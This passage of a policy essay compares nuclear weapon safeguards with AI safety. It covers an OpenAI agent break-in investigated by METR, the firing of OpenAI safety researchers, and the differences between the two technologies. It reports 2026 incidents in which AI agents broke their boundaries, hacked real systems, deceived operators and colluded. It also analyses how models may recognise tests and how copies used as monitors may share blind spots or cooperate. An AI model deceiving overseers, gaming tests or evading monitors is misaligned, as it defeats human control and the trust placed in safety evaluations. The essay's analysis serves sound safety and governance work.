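Most of the nuclear reforms followed an accident or a scandal at the organisation concerned, but by Amodei's account this delay did not follow one. The delay also put Anthropic at some disadvantage in a close race. However, Anthropic set its own standard and will judge whether it has met it.

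A longer slowdown would require competitors to join and prove that they had. In June 2026 Anthropic pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Verifying compliance with the missile treaty was also demanding. Inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, which they did by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that AI has no comparable method yet.

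Outside investigation of companies has gone further. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to examine the July break-in, and METR published a detailed report in August. By contrast, the public waited more than fifty years for the engineers' findings on the Goldsboro accident. But METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and companies can choose not to invite an investigator.

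### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside investigator also depends on what employees are free to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), gives both sides' accounts. The company said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain further.

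The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

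The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets, including safety reasons, and may be unable to discuss those reasons. But if employees believe that speaking to an assessor could get them fired, the assessor will learn less, whatever the reason for these dismissals. Peurifoy could press his objections for sixteen years partly because he worked for a laboratory outside the military chain of command, whereas OpenAI's researchers worked for the company whose systems they were questioning. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor, agreed before an investigation starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the staff who answer questions.

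## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI break down?

Sandia's engineers and OpenAI's safety researchers may have faced similar pressures, but they were trying to control very different things. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI belongs with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies because it will be part of a nation's power and could also cause mass destruction. In *AI and the A-bomb*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider the differences more significant than the similarities.

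Sceptics of the comparison mostly point to how AI spreads. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few states can produce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to control. It adds that AI's value grows gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

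These are good objections to trying to stop the spread of AI with an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they matter less for what owners do about their own systems. The Air Force took the bombs off its Thule patrol without having a monopoly on plutonium, and a company can limit what its own model can access without controlling anyone else's. Klyman and Piliero themselves want rivals to share safety technology for AI, as the Americans once did with coded locks.

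*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but finds the analogy useful in ways that don't require close similarity. Theories of deterrence provide a vocabulary for describing rivalry over AI. Past failures serve as warnings. One is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Because statesmen once took such radical plans seriously, equally ambitious ones for AI are easier to discuss.

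Hatz is right that a mismatch can be instructive, but the analogy's usefulness is then hard to refute, because a nuclear policy counts in its favour whether or not it suits AI. A stricter test would be to ask whether nuclear history is more instructive for AI than aviation, pharmaceuticals or biosecurity, the alternatives Klyman and Piliero suggest. Hatz's review cannot answer that question because it includes only works that use a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. Most of these works concern deterrence, treaties, the regulation of nuclear power or early attempts at international control. Weapon safety appears mainly in Ding's study of sharing weapon locks with rivals.

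### A weapon has no aims

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman points out that even the doomsday device people feared in the Cold War was an object, whereas an advanced AI might be an actor with a will of its own. Nuclear security essentially means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

The analogy with the strong link is weaker when an AI agent can search for the right sequence. Stray current is very unlikely to open a strong link because its pulses are random, but an agent can read the documentation, try alternatives and learn from its failures.

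Coded locks are a better model here because their designers planned for thinking opponents. These locks work by withholding something the intruder needs, whatever the intruder's intelligence or motives. Similarly, an AI system can't use a network connection that doesn't exist.

Designers of nuclear locks could assume that an intruder worked at human speed, and Narang still thinks modern locks only delay use. The two-person rule also depends on two officers rarely having the same bad intention at once. AI agents can work faster than people and in large numbers, and they may help write the software meant to confine them. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents in July and August 2026 in which models broke through their boundaries and acted against real systems. According to the report, the incidents showed that AI could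 carry out a hack from start to finish, deceive human operators and secretly collude. Designers of AI safeguards therefore have to plan for a capable opponent inside the system as well as for accidents.

### When has someone lost control?

American rules set the threshold for a nuclear detonation at four pounds of TNT, but nobody has agreed on a comparable threshold for losing control of an AI system. The operators in the summer's incidents lost control of some agents for a time, which is far short of humanity losing control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause the latter, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). There is no agreed point between these extremes at which a government should step in, and a limit such as one in a million means little until someone defines the event it applies to.

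It may also be hard to tell when a rival has reached an important threshold. After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples with paper filters, and some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. In a foreword to the report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that specialists disagree about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

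However, the nuclear threshold was not obvious either. Officials chose four pounds as a convention in 1968, more than ten years after sealed-pit weapons arrived. There is still no agreed measure for false alarms, which is partly why experts disagree so much about how dangerous the Norwegian rocket was. The Pentagon avoided the problem by using a broad list of accidents, and one of the works in Hatz's review recommends that AI developers also decide in advance which events they must report. Such a list would still miss anything that its writers had not imagined or that the AI system had hidden.

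### Useful only when it is running

A missile deters an enemy while it sits in its silo, but an AI model is useful only when it is running. The conflict between "always" working when needed and "never" causing harm therefore arises every time someone uses the model. A coded lock that sticks does no harm until a president orders the weapon's use, which has not happened since 1945, whereas a filter on an AI system obstructs some legitimate use every day.

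Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A filter stops 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks about ten harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones. Users will notice the 1,000, and the company will be tempted to loosen the filter. The company also cannot copy the safest nuclear arrangement, in which crews kept the core apart from the bomb, without giving up the benefit of the system altogether.

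The nuclear warning network is a closer parallel to AI than the warhead is. NORAD's computers were useful only while running, and they could raise a false alarm at any minute. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD corrected its procedures but kept the network on. The Thule patrol also shows that an owner can keep a useful activity while removing its most dangerous part. Similarly, an AI system that drafts reports may not need permission to run code or send messages. But much of the value of AI agents comes from letting them act, so their most useful permissions will often be the most dangerous.

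### Tests that the system may recognise

Sandia's engineers learned a great deal by burning and crushing weapon parts, since a capacitor melts at the same temperature whether or not it is being tested. An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2026 several system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, described signs that models knew or suspected they were being tested. These signs make good results harder to trust, though they don't prove that the models behaved better for that reason.

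About 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate only if the model behaves the same in tests as in use. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 trials provide evidence, and they support a limit of one in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, the limit is one in 100. Testers may not know what share of the tests the model recognises.

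Testing people raises a similar problem, as the Air Force found when its missile officers cheated on their proficiency tests. Inspectors can respond by making surprise checks and watching ordinary work, and AI developers can build tests from real tasks and monitor the model in use. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity, which nobody could do with a missile officer, though researchers still only partly understand that activity. The safest arguments don't depend on the model's behaviour at all, and they come closest to Sandia's argument from melting points. One example is showing that the model has no access to a weapon's controls.

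### Copies that fail together

The one-in-a-million claim for nuclear weapons depends on safeguards failing independently, and AI safeguards are more likely to fail for the same reason. If a company uses one copy of a model to do a task and another copy to check it, both may have the same blind spot. In the worst case the two copies may cooperate, which the strong links in a nuclear weapon can't do.

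Identical copies also change the kind of accident an owner should expect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If they fail independently, at least one fails on about 10% of days, almost always alone, and the company gets regular practice in dealing with failures. If they all have the same flaw and the same event triggers it, all 1,000 fail together about once in 27 years, and none fail on other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second the company could have a perfect record for years and then face a failure it had never practised for.

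Sandia combined different types of strong link so that a single flaw was less likely to defeat all of them. An AI company can similarly check a model with a monitor from another developer, ordinary software with fixed rules, or a human reviewer. Different models may still share errors if their developers trained them on similar data, so fixed rules and physical limits probably add more independence than a second model.

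### Private owners and military customers

The American government controls both the design and the custody of its nuclear weapons, but companies build most AI. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. The military uses the companies' products in war. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, through a system from another company, Palantir.

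Private ownership could help safety because it places some experts outside the military chain of command, as Sandia's engineers were. But a 1953 agreement gave the civilian side a permanent role in weapon design, while an AI company has only its contract. Anthropic demanded extra safeguards on military use of its AI. The Pentagon rejected them as an infringement of its authority and then declared the company a threat to the supply chain, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story. By September 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A judge in California had ruled for the company, but a federal appeals court in Washington had not yet decided.

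The Pentagon has a reasonable case that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. But the dispute shows that a designer has little power when its customer can switch to another supplier. In the 1970s the Air Force could ignore Sandia's advice about the SRAM missile, but it couldn't replace the laboratory with one that objected less.

The US government still has considerable power over private AI. On 12 June 2026 it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Shortly before, the institute's median expert had given a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Rehman writes that in a war with China the United States could use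 emergency powers to compel companies to support the military. But officials can block or requisition a model without knowing whether its design is safe.

### Wide diffusion and quick repairs

Nuclear weapons have serial numbers and guards, and their owner can recall them, but nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also cheaply remove a model's guardrails by training it on a little more data. An owner's care therefore protects everyone less with AI than with nuclear weapons. An accidental nuclear explosion would have mostly regional effects unless it started a war, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's loss of control over its AI would endanger all states.

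The most advanced AI systems are less widespread because training them takes large numbers of specialised chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, according to Klyman and Piliero. If the worst dangers appear first in the most capable models, a few companies will encounter them before anyone else. That could give others some warning, but perhaps not much, because many models just one generation behind are free to download.

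AI also changes much faster than weapons do. In the 1970s the government could spend about two years studying the safety of its nuclear stockpile, but an AI model could easily be replaced before a study that long was finished. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to its AI strategy (2026). *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) concludes that governance must work at "software speed". For safety reviews, that probably means checking a developer's methods continuously and reserving longer studies for large changes.

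AI's clearest advantage is that it is easier to repair. Sandia needed about four years from the start of design to the first planned safety kit for one type of bomb. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user within hours, and can withdraw a new version that is worse. It cannot do this for copies that people have downloaded. A faulty update also spreads as quickly as a good one, so companies have a reason to release updates in stages. Investigators can also rerun a model on the inputs that preceded a failure, whereas those who studied the Goldsboro accident could not repeat it.

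### Will the institutions that accepted nuclear risk accept AI risk?

American security institutions eventually treated their own nuclear weapons as a hazard, but this is limited evidence that they will do the same with AI, because it is a single history, mostly from one country. Institutions can also admit a risk without giving anything up to reduce it, and in the nuclear case the two steps were years apart. In the 1950s, military analysts estimated the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, but the SRAM stayed on alert until 1990.

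Many people in national security already admit the risk from AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American practitioners, 87% of whom had served in government. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of a catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that news did not affect the answers. But the sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, and more than half worked on technology or technology policy. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

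The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The 1957 report on nuclear accidents also accepted some risk for the sake of readiness, but it included a calculation of how much. The published AI strategy orders measurements of how quickly units adopt AI and how much they use it, but sets no limit for accidents. It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Walske set the 1968 nuclear safety limits in a letter, not a law, so the board could waive an AI rule made in the same way.

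Nuclear reforms usually followed an event that embarrassed the people in charge. The summer's incidents did that too, and in one respect they were better evidence than Sandia's burned boards, which showed only that an accident was possible. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. But nobody died, and no foreign government could complain of contaminated land. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed public fears about AI as a "doom loop" and said the market, industry cooperation and work with the government could reduce the harms.

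Reformers also needed experts with the standing to object. In February 2026, the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The department reported 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Other officials also review AI systems, so the office's staffing is only a rough sign of the department's priorities. GAO recommended that the department address the office's staffing needs and clarify who is responsible for what.

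Outside pressure is growing, as it did before Cheney removed the SRAM. A bipartisan Senate bill would make the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Other bills would require "kill switches" in powerful models and the disclosure of serious incidents (Israel Hayom, 2026). For now, the White House has asked developers to submit models for voluntary testing up to 30 days before release. It has also worked with companies on safety measures it has kept secret, and lawmakers have called its strategy "ad hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

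By the time the military gave up the airborne alert and the SRAM, both had lost some of their value. This is the condition most clearly missing with AI. Military AI is becoming more valuable, and the Pentagon describes it as a race. If officials behave as they did with nuclear weapons, they will accept better logs, access controls, incident reports and other safeguards that let them keep using the newest models. They will resist waiting for a safety review before fielding a model, unless an accident makes the delay look more acceptable or a rival agrees to wait too.
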